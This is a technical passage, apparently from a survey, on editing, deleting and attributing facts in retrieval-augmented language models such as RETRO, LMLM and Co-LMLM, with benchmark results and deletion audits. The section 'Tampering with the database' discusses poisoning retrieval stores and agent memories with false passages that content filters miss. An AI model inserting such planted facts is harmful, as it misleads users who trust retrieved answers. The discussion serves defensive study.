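The new index helped most with names that rarely appeared in the news, while the new weights helped most with common names. The language model had learned more about common names, but the search was less accurate for them, ranking the right passage first 5 percentage points less often than for rare names. This supports the expectation that editing the database gives more control over rare facts. Search accuracy is a second reason for this, because when thousands of articles mention the same person, the search has many similar passages to choose from.

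A model's weights can also be updated without training from scratch. Fine-tuning on one month's articles took 95% fewer steps than full retraining and caused little forgetting. RETRO's stored keys would stay valid during this fine-tuning.

If a benchmark's answers are fixed, a good database update can lower the score. On Natural Questions, Atlas scored 64.0% with Wikipedia from December 2018, close to when Google collected the questions, and 59.6% with Wikipedia from December 2021. The expected answer to a question about when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham is 2018, but Ireland won there again in 2022.

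### Old and new text in the same database

An index swap removes the old version of every article. Many databases simply grow, so outdated statements stay next to current ones. Gade and Jetcheva (2024), in *It's About Time*, built an index of 50,000 passages about tennis tournaments from 1978 to 2019. When they asked who had won Wimbledon, Atlas could find passages about Wimbledon but had no reliable way to pick the latest final. Their system, TempRALM, adds a time score to the usual score for similar meaning:

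$$\mathrm{score}(q, d) = s(q, d) + \tau(t_q, t_d)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between the question $q$ and the passage $d$. To get the time score $\tau$, the system divides a constant by the time between them, $t_q - t_d$, and rescales the result to the same range as $s$. Before rescaling, a passage from 30 days before the question scores ten times as high as one from 300 days before. The system ignores any passage dated after the question. This method improved results by up to 74% over Atlas without retraining.

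Tennis results are an easy case because each passage has one date and the most recent final is always the right one, whereas a recent web page may repeat an old fact. Liška and colleagues worked with news, which is closer to ordinary text, and put dates in front of both articles and questions. The retriever then found the right passage among its first 20 results for 57% of questions about recent events, compared with 43% without dates. The dates did not help with questions about older events.

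RETRO's search compares only BERT vectors, so it doesn't favor newer text. An operator could add a time score without retraining, but would have to decide which date to search for. This is harder for a chunk of running text, which may describe any period, than for a question, which is asked on a particular date.

*Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) compared dated records with facts trained into weights. The tests used a model with 3 billion weights and invented facts that change, such as a person who prefers Boston and later Seattle. One approach stored the facts in LoRA adapters and gave the model the current time as a list of numbers. The other retrieved four dated records and put them in the prompt. The researchers asked each question for a time before the change and a time after it, and counted the pair as correct only if both answers were. The adapters got 0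 of 62 pairs right, and retrieval got all 62.

The adapters could store facts, and one recalled 92 out of 100 in a separate test, but they failed to choose the version that applied at a given time. The retrieval system used a filter that made this choice easier by discarding every record dated after the time in question. In earlier tests without the filter, retrieval got only 9% and 18% of pairs right, although it still correctly answered 89% of the questions about the time after the change. The filter therefore matters mainly for questions about the past. The experiment covers one small model, invented facts and a single time gap that the adapters had not seen in training, so it doesn't show that weights can never learn dates.

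### When a passage contradicts the weights

Retrieving the right passage doesn't guarantee the right answer, because the model may still answer from what it learned in training. Early tests of such conflicts put a false statement in a passage and checked whether the model would change a correct answer to match it. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite case, which is closer to a real update, in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They asked several models questions from six benchmarks without any supporting text, kept the questions the models got wrong, and then supplied a real document containing the right answer.

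The models kept their old answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. On average, about 77% of answers became correct, and about 21% changed to a different wrong answer. The models thus misread the document roughly ten times as often as they ignored it.

When a model did keep its old answer, that answer often appeared in the document too. For example, one model answered "Beyoncé" when asked who headlined a Super Bowl halftime show. It gave the same answer when given a document that said Coldplay had headlined the show with Beyoncé as a guest. Having the old answer in the document made Llama 2 with 7 billion weights 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep it.

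To test whether the name itself was responsible, Kortukov and colleagues added the old answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, the same model then kept its old answer 12.5% of the time instead of 1.4%. Blanking out the old answer in documents that contained it had a smaller effect. Accuracy hardly changed, because the models mostly switched to another wrong answer. Some of the models' apparent attachment to old answers therefore comes from misreading the text they are given.

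This bias is a problem for updates because the announcement of a new office-holder usually names the previous one. It could be stronger in RETRO, which processes passages through a two-layer encoder and has no instructions to answer from them. The models in these tests had the document in their prompt and were instructed to take the answer from it.

### Correcting a saved reading

RETRO encodes passages on demand, so a correction takes effect immediately. Other systems save computation by storing the internal state a model reaches after reading a document. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) measured what it takes to keep such a state current in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Each token's state depends on all the text before it, so changing one sentence makes the saved state for all later text out of date.

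Shepard also tested compressed versions of these states, which require training. Updating one with only the new material took a fifteenth of the compute needed to retrain it from scratch, but after thirteen updates it did no better than one that had never been updated. Mixing in half of the older training data kept accuracy within ten points of retraining from scratch, with about half the compute.

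The alternative is to leave the old memory alone and supply corrections beside it. On questions that required combining two facts, the model used a single correction only about a third of the time. With 512 revisions, that fell below a tenth. A search ranked the right correction first every time, but the model still did far worse than when it read the whole current text, so finding the correction wasn't the problem. The model used more than nine tenths of corrections worded to name the question they answered, but only a tenth of those that gave only a labelled value.

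The single-correction result also held when the model reread the outdated text instead of using a saved state. Operators should therefore remove or rewrite old text where possible, rather than only adding a correction.

### One edit in RETRO, step by step

Suppose Tom Adair succeeds Ruth Kessler as chief executive of Harlow Mills, a fictional flour company, and an operator wants RETRO to name Adair when asked who runs the company.

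The operator first has to find every chunk that refers to Kessler. A plain text search is better for this than RETRO's own search, because the BERT key for a passage about wheat prices may barely reflect one name in it. But a search for "Ruth Kessler" misses "Ms Kessler", "she", "the company's boss since 2016" and names written in another script. If the program searches chunk by chunk, it also misses the name when "Ruth" ends one chunk and "Kessler" starts the next. Searching whole documents avoids missing these split names. To find the other references, the operator can list every document that mentions Harlow Mills and check the ones that discuss its management.

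Replacing the name everywhere would create new errors. A sentence saying that Kessler opened a mill in Leeds in 2014 should stay as it is. The operator has to separate statements about the present from statements about the past. An old news report that calls Kessler the chief executive may need a date rather than a new name.

Next come the entries themselves. Suppose a company profile has four chunks, A to D, and the outdated sentence is in B. B is also the continuation in A's entry, so the correction affects two entries:

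| Entry | Key computed from | Text stored | What the operator changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A and B | text only |
| 2 | B | B and C | text and key |
| 3 | C | C and D | nothing |

If the operator corrects only entry 2, entry 1 still supplies Kessler's name. The table also applies only if the new sentence has exactly as many tokens as the old one. If it is one token shorter, every later chunk boundary moves, and the operator has to split the rest of the document into chunks again and recompute their keys. Running BERT on a few dozen chunks takes little time compared with finding and judging the old passages.

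The operator then adds new text. Kortukov and colleagues found that models are more likely to keep an outdated answer when the new text also contains that answer, as a press release saying that Adair succeeds Kessler does. A separate passage that says "Tom Adair is the chief executive of Harlow Mills" avoids this. Any old passages still in the database may also be retrieved instead of the new ones. With two neighbours per chunk, two leftover profiles of Kessler can take both places, leaving none for a passage about Adair.

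Even with a perfect database, RETRO can still write "Kessler" in several situations:

- **The first chunk.** The prompt "The chief executive of Harlow Mills is" is shorter than a chunk, so without padding the name comes from the weights.
- **A change of subject.** If an article about wheat prices turns to Harlow Mills halfway through a chunk, the current passages are still about wheat.
- **Facts that depend on the edit.** Asked where the head of Harlow Mills went to university, RETRO needs both Adair's name and Adair's education. The database may say nothing about Adair's education and a lot about Kessler's. Editing the weights often fails on such linked facts too.

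Running the same prompts with retrieval off shows the operator what the weights alone would answer, and so which prompts are most at risk.

The operator should also test questions that have nothing to do with Harlow Mills. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) enlarged the web index of a question-answering system from one part to seven and kept everything else the same. They asked 400 questions from Natural Questions twice with each index. Two answers from the same index disagreed in meaning 10.9% of the time, while answers from different indexes disagreed 21.1% of the time, so enlarging the index added about 10 points of disagreement. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, because gains and losses mostly cancelled out and some wrong answers changed to other wrong answers. On 40 questions, the system gave one answer both times with the small index and a different answer both times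 with the large one. For example, one answer changed from "The Devastator" to "The Executor", a different ship.

Correcting one company's pages should change far fewer answers than making the database seven times larger, but an overall accuracy score could easily miss those changes. Asking each question at least twice before the edit and at least twice after it separates the effect of the edit from the model's ordinary variation.

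### Tampering with the database

Anyone who can add text to the database can use the same method to insert a false fact. More than half of RETRO's evaluation database comes from web pages, which outsiders write, so an attacker may not need access to the operator's computers.

Models have little protection against a false passage that looks relevant. Shepard found that the model adopted a false correction almost as readily as a true one, as long as the correction named the question. Kortukov and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave up correct answers more often when the false text looked realistic. Strong memories in the weights may make a model somewhat more resistant to false text, but they also get in the way of legitimate updates.

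Filters that inspect the text have done poorly. Shepard cites two 2026 studies of AI agents with stored memories, in which planted entries steered later answers and content screening failed to catch them. NVIDIA's team tried a related filter against toxic text, fetching up to ten neighbours for each chunk and giving RETRO the two least toxic. RETRO still wrote toxic text for 39% of prompts, compared with 40% without the filter. The team suspects that the more distant neighbours resembled the text too little for RETRO to attend to them much. Replacing the whole database with Wikipedia worked better, which suggests that choosing sources carefully may protect more than checking passages one at a time.

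A false fact is harder to filter than an insult because its wording can be ordinary. Since RETRO's retriever is frozen, a planted passage's key never changes, and the passage keeps matching the same queries until someone removes it or adds closer matches. Removing it is simple once someone has found it. If the model never trained on the passage, the weights hold no copy, so deleting it from both database entries that contain it is enough. An operator who records where each passage came from, and when, can also remove everything else from the same source.

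## Deleting facts, and training models not to memorise them

Deleting a fact is harder than correcting one, because the model must no longer be able to produce the fact from either the database or its own weights, whereas a correction gives it new text to copy. People usually ask for deletion to protect their privacy. An operator can remove private text from RETRO's database, but until then RETRO can copy it directly. To keep private information out of the weights as well, Borgeaud and colleagues suggest training them with differential privacy and adding private text only to the database.

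Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the result of training. Suppose two training sets, $D$ and $D'$, differ in a single record, and let $S$ be any set of possible trained models. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, including someone's record in the training data makes any training outcome at most about 11% more likely, so the weights reveal very little about that record. The usual method caps the effect of each training example on the weights and then adds random noise. This method makes rare details hard to learn, which should hurt RETRO less than an ordinary model because the database can supply them.

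But the guarantee would be hard to achieve with RETRO's data. It covers one record, and web text often contains many copies of the same passage. With ten copies, the factor grows from $e^{0.1}$ to $e^{1}$, or about 2.7. A document in the training database can also be retrieved as a neighbour of other documents, so it affects training steps besides its own. Leaving private text out of training and adding it to the database afterwards is simpler. Borgeaud and colleagues tried neither approach.

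### Deleting a record and deleting a fact

Even when a model's weights don't store a fact, deleting a document that contains it may not keep it out of the system's answers. Tavakoli and Sanderson (2026), in *Deletion Isn't Enough*, point out that a duty not to disclose often applies to a statement, while systems with retrieval enforce it by removing or restricting access to documents. Such a system can appear to comply and still disclose the fact in its answers, and most evaluations don't check for this.

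Suppose Ruth Kessler, the former chief executive of the fictional Harlow Mills, asks an operator to remove an article about her heart operation. The operator deletes every chunk of it, both as a neighbour and as a continuation. The database still contains a report that Kessler missed the annual meeting while recovering from surgery, and an interview in which her brother mentions visiting her on a cardiac ward. Neither passage mentions a heart operation, but a model given both could infer it. If the model was trained on the original article, the information may also be stored in its weights. A test of deletion therefore has to distinguish between facts stored in the model's weights and facts it can infer from the remaining text.

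### Leaving facts out of the training loss

Externalisation keeps facts out of a model's weights by not training the model to predict them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built small models this way in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. In their example, a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the model should learn that people have birth dates and mothers, because this applies to every biography, but Napoleon's own birth date applies almost nowhere else and can stay in a database. The conference version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026), added more tests. Both versions use the abbreviation LMLM.

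An LMLM database stores each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon", "Birth Date" and "August 15, 1769". To build it, Zhao and colleagues first had GPT-4o mark the facts in a small sample of passages. GPT-4o could read each passage to the end, so it sometimes marked lookups that a model writing from left to right could not have predicted from the preceding text. To remove these, they discarded the 10% of lookups that a partly trained model predicted least well. They then trained a model with 8 billion weights on the cleaned sample and used it to mark the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced 54.6 million facts about 9.5 million entities.

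The program inserts each lookup into the training text just before the fact it supplies. The Napoleon sentence then has four parts:

| Part of the training text | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | yes |
| Query: Napoleon, Birth Date | yes |
| Value from the database: August 15, 1769 | no |
| "August 15, 1769", as in the original sentence | yes |

The loss is the usual one with a mask $m_t$:

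$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The mask is 0 for the tokens of the looked-up value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens. The original date still counts towards the loss, but the looked-up date comes immediately before it, so the model can predict it by copying. As the earlier calculation of RETRO's training showed, a word that the model already predicts with near certainty creates almost no pressure to memorise. An LMLM gets this direct help with every fact that the annotation model has marked, while RETRO gets it with only some words.

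When an LMLM writes new text, it generates the query itself. The program converts the query into a vector and looks for the most similar entry. If the similarity is at least 0.6, it inserts that entry's value and the model continues. Otherwise it inserts the word "unknown".

The queries still count towards the loss, which may leave some private information in the weights. One training document contains a lookup with the entity "Joseph Charles Avellone III" and the relation "CEO Of". The company's name is masked from the loss, but the query alone could teach the model that Avellone ran a company. A lookup for the date of Kessler's heart operation would mask the date, but the model would still be trained on the query's mention of the operation.

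### Results and costs

Zhao and colleagues compared each LMLM with an ordinary model of the same design, trained on the same Wikipedia text but without lookups. The table shows the results for the largest pair, with 382 million weights each, and for Meta's Llama 2, which has 7 billion. FactScore breaks a generated biography into single claims and measures the share that a trusted source supports. T-REx tests whether a model can complete factual statements, and this version of PopQA contains questions about rarely viewed subjects.

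| Benchmark | Ordinary model, 382M | LMLM, 382M | Llama 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 14.0% | 31.9% | 34.0% |
| T-REx | 52.0% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| PopQA | 22.7% | 50.8% | 29.2% |

The LMLM performs nearly as well as a model about 18 times its size on the first two tests and far better on rare subjects. FactScore rose by 9.5 to 20.5 points across the four sizes tested. Wikipedia is a favourable domain because most of these questions ask for facts that fit into an entity, a relation and a value.

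An ordinary model with retrieval is a stronger comparison. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-2, with 355 million weights, four Wikipedia passages in its prompt. It scored 20.1% on FactScore and 37.5% on PopQA, against 23.9% and 52.0% for an LMLM of the same size. On T-REx, GPT-2 scored higher, at 75.8% against 58.7%, probably because the test sentences come from Wikipedia and the search could find them word for word. GPT-2 was trained on different text from the LMLM and was not trained to use retrieved passages, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better in general.

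Removing facts from the loss did not noticeably harm language understanding. On five standard tests, the LMLM with 382 million weights averaged 37.8% and its ordinary counterpart 37.7%. But guessing would score 30.7%, so there is little room for a difference to appear between models this small.

The method took about 3.2 times as much computation as training the ordinary model. Marking the facts took about 1.5 times as much, though the marked text can be reused for later models, and training with the lookups took 1.7 times as much. Writing each token also took 2.2 times as long.

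This drawback may be partly avoidable. In an experiment with a smaller model, Zhao and colleagues ranked the facts by how much a lookup helped the model predict the following words, then externalised only some of them. Externalising the top half raised FactScore from 10.1% to 26.1%, and externalising everything raised it to 30.6%. Half the lookups therefore gave 78% of the gain. However, an operator who wants to be able to delete any fact has to externalise all of them.

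### What an LMLM still knows without its database

Zhao and colleagues also tested the models with the database switched off, as Borgeaud and colleagues had done with RETRO. Without its database, the largest LMLM scored 12.8% on FactScore and 38.5% on T-REx, compared with 14.0% and 52.0% for the ordinary model.

RETRO[OFF] predicted text about as well as its baseline, whereas the LMLM does clearly worse than its counterpart on T-REx at every size tested. This is good evidence that the masked loss keeps some facts out of the weights. But the LMLM still completes nearly three quarters as many T-REx statements as the ordinary model. Some of these statements take little memorised knowledge to complete. For example, one begins "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and "actor" is a reasonable guess for someone with a Wikipedia article. Others may be facts that the annotation model failed to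 mark, so they stayed in the loss. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains.

FactScore is less informative here because it measures the share of claims that are correct. A model that makes vaguer claims can therefore score well without having memorised more facts. The smallest LMLM scored 14.9% without its database, while the ordinary model scored 10.7%.

### Forgetting invented authors

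The first deletion test used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 authors. The authors are invented, so a model can only know about them from the benchmark's training text. The aim is to make a model forget 5% of the material while keeping the rest. Ideally, the model then behaves like one that never trained on that 5%. TOFU compares the two with a statistical test, and a p-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference. A separate utility score measures how well the model answers other questions.

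| Model | Utility | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 0.60 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Never trained on the 5% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| NPO, which retrains the weights to forget | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.58 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| LMLM training applied to Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| LMLM, 382M | 0.43 | 0.70 |

The researchers made the LMLMs forget by deleting the relevant database entries, and both LMLMs then passed the test. NPO also passed, but it reduced the model's utility by a quarter. SimNPO preserved the model's utility but did not make it forget. The 382-million-weight LMLM has a low utility score, but it is much smaller than the other models, and the deletion did not cause the low score.

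The conditions were easier than those of a real deletion request. GPT-4o marked the facts in all 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, and the researchers assumed that the database held everything the models needed to forget. No other documents mentioned these authors. Some scores depend on the probabilities a model gives to its answers. Zhao and colleagues calculated these probabilities on the marked text for LMLMs and on ordinary text for the other models, so those scores aren't strictly comparable. A high p-value also means only that the test didn't detect a difference.

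Zhao and colleagues also tested editing, using questions that require combining several facts. After edits to the database, an LMLM answered 69.6% of 1,000 such questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier method. One edit can change other answers that depend on it because the model looks up each fact separately. If it finds that someone is now a citizen of Japan, it can then look up Japan's capital. These results show what is possible with a database of correct facts, which the test supplied.

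### An audit fact by fact

TOFU gives one p-value for a whole set of deletions. It can't show whether a particular fact survived, or where. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, asked the 382-million-weight LMLM about each fact under three conditions:

- **FULL:** the fact is in the database and retrieval is on.
- **DEL-ON:** the fact is gone from the database but retrieval is still on.
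- **DEL-OFF:** the fact is gone and retrieval is off.

Before each deletion, the program listed the fact's entry and every other entry that stated the same fact under different names. It removed them all and checked that none was left. The model then answered the same prompt in each condition. Let $Y(f, c)$ be its answer about fact $f$ in condition $c$, and $o$ the correct answer. Raeesi and Roed define two quantities, each of which is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

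$$L(f) = \mathbb{I}[Y(f, \text{DEL-OFF}) = o]$$

$$R(f) = \mathbb{I}[Y(f, \text{DEL-ON}) = o \text{ and } Y(f, \text{DEL-OFF}) \neq o]$$

$L$ measures leakage from the weights. $R$ counts the facts that the model recovers only when it can search.

Raeesi and Roed took 100 facts from the released LMLM database. They also built twelve small databases about countries, politicians and sport, in four versions designed to make deletion harder in different ways. The Base version has one entry per fact. The Alias version holds the facts only under alternative names. The Noise version adds other entries that lead to the same answer, and the Collision version adds similar entries with different answers. They tested 2,038 facts in total, each with six styles of prompt, making 12,228 deletions.

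| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion ($L + R$) |
|---|---|---|
| Released LMLM facts | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | about 33% | 13.6% |

The leakage from the weights was 0.11%, or 14 answers in 12,228. Nearly all the answers that survived deletion came from retrieval. In one example, the program deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but the search then returned another entry giving it as the seat of government of the "Government of United States". In the Collision version, the search returned the country's largest city, so the model named New York City as the capital. When a deletion request concerns a person, replacing a private fact with a plausible but false one may be no improvement.

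The wording of the prompt affected accuracy much less than the contents of the database did. After deletion, the share of correct answers ranged from 6.1% when the model filled a gap in a sentence to 9.9% for direct questions.

### Why two measures agree

Raeesi and Roed also recorded the rate of retrieval artifacts, which are correct answers in DEL-ON when none of the retrieved entries states the deleted fact. This rate matched $R$ almost exactly throughout the audit. They prove that the match mostly follows from the definitions, so it provides little independent confirmation.

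Let $G(f)$ be 1 if a retrieved entry states the deleted fact and 0 if none does. The artifact measure is then

$$A(f) = \mathbb{I}[Y(f, \text{DEL-ON}) = o]\,(1 - G(f))$$

If the weights don't leak the fact, then $L(f) = 0$. The model is therefore wrong in DEL-OFF, and $R(f)$ depends only on whether it is right in DEL-ON. If the deletion was also complete, no remaining entry states the fact, so $G(f) = 0$ and $A(f)$ also depends only on whether the model is right in DEL-ON. $R(f)$ and $A(f)$ must then be equal. Their agreement confirms that the program removed every entry it was meant to remove, but we can't learn anything more from it about how the model recovered the answers.

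The few mismatches fit this explanation. For direct questions about sport in the Noise database, $R$ is 4.4% and the artifact rate is 5.6%, a difference of two facts out of 160. The model also answered two of those 160 correctly with retrieval off. A fact that it gets right with retrieval both on and off can count as an artifact but never towards $R$.

"Artifact" is also a slightly misleading name. The entry about the seat of government is true and reveals the answer, and someone who wanted the capital deleted would say the operator had missed a copy.

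### How far to trust the audit

A leakage rate of 0.11% is hard to reconcile with the 38.5% that the same model scored on T-REx without its database. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because T-REx accepts a correct word anywhere in the first five words of an answer, while the audit requires the whole answer to match. When the model completed statements about countries from the Base database in DEL-OFF, none of its 100 answers matched exactly, but on average they contained 18% of the words in the correct answers, the highest figure in the audit. Some of these answers were probably correct but followed by extra text, although a shared word such as "United" would also count towards the 18%. Most of the audit's other figures were between 1% and 6%, but the true leakage is probably well above 0.11%.

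The researchers' method of switching retrieval off may also hide some knowledge. In their example of a leak, the lookup returns "unknown" and the model gives the right answer anyway. But if the lookup usually returns "unknown" in place of a value, the model may repeat that word even when its weights could supply the answer. This setting shows what an ordinary user would see after a deletion, but someone trying to extract a fact could block the lookup completely, as Zhao and colleagues' own test was meant to do.

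If no entry was similar enough to the query, the audit's program still returned the closest one, whereas an LMLM can return "unknown". This probably explains why the model recovered some answers even in the Base databases. Two politicians may belong to the same party, for example, so the wrong person's entry can supply the right value. A stricter setting might lower all the recovery rates.

However, the averages include many facts that the model could not state in the first place. For three of the twelve custom databases, it answered almost nothing correctly even before the deletions, so those results can't show whether deletion made it forget. These three databases account for nearly a quarter of the 12,228 deletions. Excluding the one from the Noise version raises the share of correct answers after deletion from 13.6% to about 21%. For the Noise database about countries alone, the model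 recovered between 23% and 46% of the facts, depending on the style of prompt.

The 0.7% for the released facts is uncertain too. It represents four correct answers out of 600, and the full database of 54.6 million facts may contain many more related entries. Raeesi and Roed leave an audit at that scale to future work. They tested only one small model, with one search method and simple facts in English. Their conclusion that deletion depends mainly on the database's administrator is reasonable for this model, but the recovery rates are weak evidence about other databases.

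They suggest deleting every entry that is similar enough to the target, or storing alternative names as links to a single record. Links would make it easier to delete everything stored under those names, but would leave the entry for the seat of government in place. A similarity limit might delete that entry, but could also mistakenly delete the one for the country's largest city.

### Searching without a written query

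Most sentences don't divide neatly into an entity, a relation and a value, and a written query takes time to generate. Co-LMLM, by Feldman and colleagues, avoids both problems by storing short pieces of ordinary text in its database and searching with one of the model's internal vectors instead of a written query.

Co-LMLM produces a special marker where a fact should go. The program takes the model's final vector at that marker, finds the closest key in the database and inserts the matching text. The model then continues writing. Because the vector can reflect all the text so far, the query can be more specific than a name and a relation.

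The model has to learn to produce useful vectors. For training, an annotation model writes a question for each marked fact, such as "When was Napoleon born?", and Co-LMLM reads the question and produces a vector for it. Training pulls the vector at the marker towards the vector of its own question and away from those of other questions in the same batch. Let $s_{ik}$ be the similarity between the marker vector of fact $i$ and the vector of question $k$. In one direction, the loss for fact $i$ is then

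$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{(s_{ik} - s_{ii})/0.07}\Big)$$

If the similarity is 0.9 for the right question and 0.6 for a single wrong one, the loss is only about 0.014. If the two similarities were swapped, the loss would be about 4.3, because dividing them by 0.07 magnifies the difference. Feldman and colleagues average this loss with its counterpart from questions to facts, multiply the average by 0.25 and add the result to the ordinary prediction loss, which excludes the marked facts.

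They had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark the facts in 60,000 documents and trained two small models on the results. On 25 new documents, the small models missed 19 of 723 facts. But only 76% of the annotations were fully correct, and some of the questions revealed facts the model was not supposed to learn. Any fact the annotation misses stays in the loss, so even a low error rate would leave many facts in the weights when the training text is large.

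The Wikipedia database contains about 240 million pieces of text. Feldman and colleagues also rebuilt the original LMLM with better annotations and the same training set-up, so the comparison in the table below is fair. All the models have about 360 million weights.

| Benchmark | Ordinary model | LMLM, rebuilt | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, no database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% | 6.0% |
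| PopQA | 16.2% | 26.6% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
| SimpleQA | 0.3% | 5.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| T-REx | 46.3% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 27.4% |
| FactScore | 10.0% | 22.9% | 34.2% | 18.7% |

Co-LMLM clearly beats the earlier design on every benchmark except T-REx, where they tie. A version trained on 90 billion tokens of web text reached 21.7% on SimpleQA, about the same as OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini.

Feldman and colleagues take Co-LMLM's large drop without its database as evidence that the facts have moved out of the weights. Comparing it with the ordinary model is a better test, because any model that relied on a good database would show a large drop. On TriviaQA and PopQA, Co-LMLM without its database scores only slightly below the ordinary model, which also scored low. T-REx is more informative, because Co-LMLM's weights complete 27.4% of the statements and the ordinary model's complete 46.3%. The version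 trained on web text shows a similar gap on T-REx (33.3% against 50.5%), and on TriviaQA it scored about half as much as its ordinary counterpart (9.2% against 18.6%). These results show that the facts are partly separated from the weights.

Co-LMLM also passed the TOFU test after the researchers deleted the relevant entries, with no loss of utility. Raeesi and Roed audited only the earlier design, so it is unclear how often Co-LMLM recovers deleted facts from related text. The risk may be higher, because every marked mention of a fact becomes its own entry, and an operator can't tell from a stored piece of text such as "1969" whom it is about. The operator would have to find the entries through the database's links to their source documents.

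Co-LMLM's keys come from the model itself, so further training can make them out of date, a problem RETRO avoids by freezing its retriever. Feldman and colleagues leave this problem for later work. The model also decides when to search and sometimes answers without searching. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

### Memory banks that people cannot read

Another group of methods separates facts from the rest of the network but stores them as trained numbers. The model learns a large bank of extra vectors or weights, sometimes arranged in a hierarchy, and uses only the part that suits the current text. Memory³, for example, stores facts as attention keys and values that the model can load as needed. The related method MemSinks trains certain neurons to store memorised text, so that an operator can later switch those neurons off.

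Like RETRO's database, such a bank lets a model store more without using all of it for every word. Feldman and colleagues object that people can't directly inspect or edit these memories. An operator who knows which part of a bank belongs to a document may be able to make the model forget the document by removing that part. But the operator can't read the bank to check whether another part holds the same fact, and can't edit it to change a date. In their comparison of methods, Zhao and colleagues credit MemSinks with support for forgetting but not with better factual accuracy, and Memory³ with the reverse.

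A text database at least allows such checks. Raeesi and Roed could see that the entry about the seat of government had supplied the deleted answer. If the facts had been stored as vectors, they would still have seen that the answer survived, but they would have had no sentence to find and delete.

### The same three conditions for RETRO

None of these studies ran the audit on RETRO, but its design and published results suggest what would happen. In DEL-OFF, RETRO reads no passages, so deleting them changes nothing and the condition is the same as RETRO[OFF]. RETRO's training loss includes every fact in its training text, and RETRO[OFF] predicts text about as well as an ordinary model, so RETRO[OFF] should recall facts about as often as an ordinary model of its size.

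Deletion, like editing, should therefore work best for details that appeared only once or twice in the training text. Private details are often this rare, but RETRO's weights may still hold some of them, so an operator would have to test for each one.

In DEL-ON, RETRO would probably recover more than the LMLM did, because RETRO's database contains ordinary web pages, which repeat and imply facts in far more ways than a list of entities and values. A passage left in the database might also make the model more likely to produce a fact stored in its weights. For instance, a passage about Kessler's recovery could make RETRO more likely to mention the operation, even if it would not have done so without the passage. The audit would count this towards $R$, as if the fact had come from the database. Raeesi and Roed's proof would not apply, because it assumes that the weights don't leak.

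A fair audit of RETRO would test only facts that the model states correctly in FULL, with prompts padded to 64 tokens so that retrieval can affect the first word of the answer. It should count a correct answer even if it appears inside longer text. It would also need a comparison model never trained on the facts, as in TOFU, to show how many correct answers are lucky guesses.

Training RETRO with LMLM's mask would mean leaving some facts unmasked, so that the model could still learn to copy from its neighbours. In LMLM's training text, each marked fact appears twice, first as a looked-up value excluded from the loss and then as ordinary text that the model learns to copy. In RETRO's training text, a fact usually appears once, so masking it would also remove the signal that teaches RETRO to copy it from a neighbour.

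Leaving whole documents out of training avoids this difficulty. Zhao and colleagues cite SILO, a model that excluded certain sources from training and still predicted text competitively by retrieving from them. RETRO already works this way for the part of its database that it never trained on. If a private detail appears only there, RETRO[OFF] can only guess it, and an operator can delete the detail permanently by finding and removing every passage that states or implies it.

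## Tracing a statement to its source

An operator who wants to correct or delete something RETRO has written first needs to find out where it came from, which researchers call attribution. This involves three separate questions: which passages the search returned, which words the output shares with them, and what caused RETRO to write those words. The first has an exact answer because the program can log every passage it retrieves. Counting shared words is almost as easy. Finding the cause takes an experiment, which may show that no passage was responsible.

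### How DeepMind inspected the output

Borgeaud and colleagues lay a text out in a table where each row shows one chunk beside the two passages the search returned for it. RETRO uses those passages to predict the next chunk, so a reader has to compare the passages in one row with the chunk in the row below.

Colours mark where the text matches the passages retrieved for the preceding chunk. A token's colour shows the length of the longest matching run of tokens that ends there, from 0 to "5 or more". The paper calls this length the longest common prefix, and Norlund and colleagues later grouped tokens by the same kind of count. The researchers colour the passages too, so a reader can trace a match starting from either text.

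A second colouring shows how much retrieval helped. For each token, it gives the loss of RETRO[OFF] minus the loss of RETRO[ON], which is the same as

$$\log \frac{p_{\mathrm{ON}}}{p_{\mathrm{OFF}}}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ON}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{OFF}}$ are the probabilities of that token with and without retrieval. The colour scale stops at 0.5 in each direction. With natural logarithms, 0.5 means that the probability rose by a factor of 1.65. A word that goes from 0.5 to 0.83 therefore gets the same colour as one that goes from 0.001 to 0.9, although RETRO would probably have written the first word anyway.

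### Matching words in other people's articles

Borgeaud and colleagues describe three cases from the Wikipedia articles of September 2021 as specific facts that RETRO extracted from its neighbours. Retrieval made all three much easier to predict, but the retrieved passages differ in how well they support the articles' statements.

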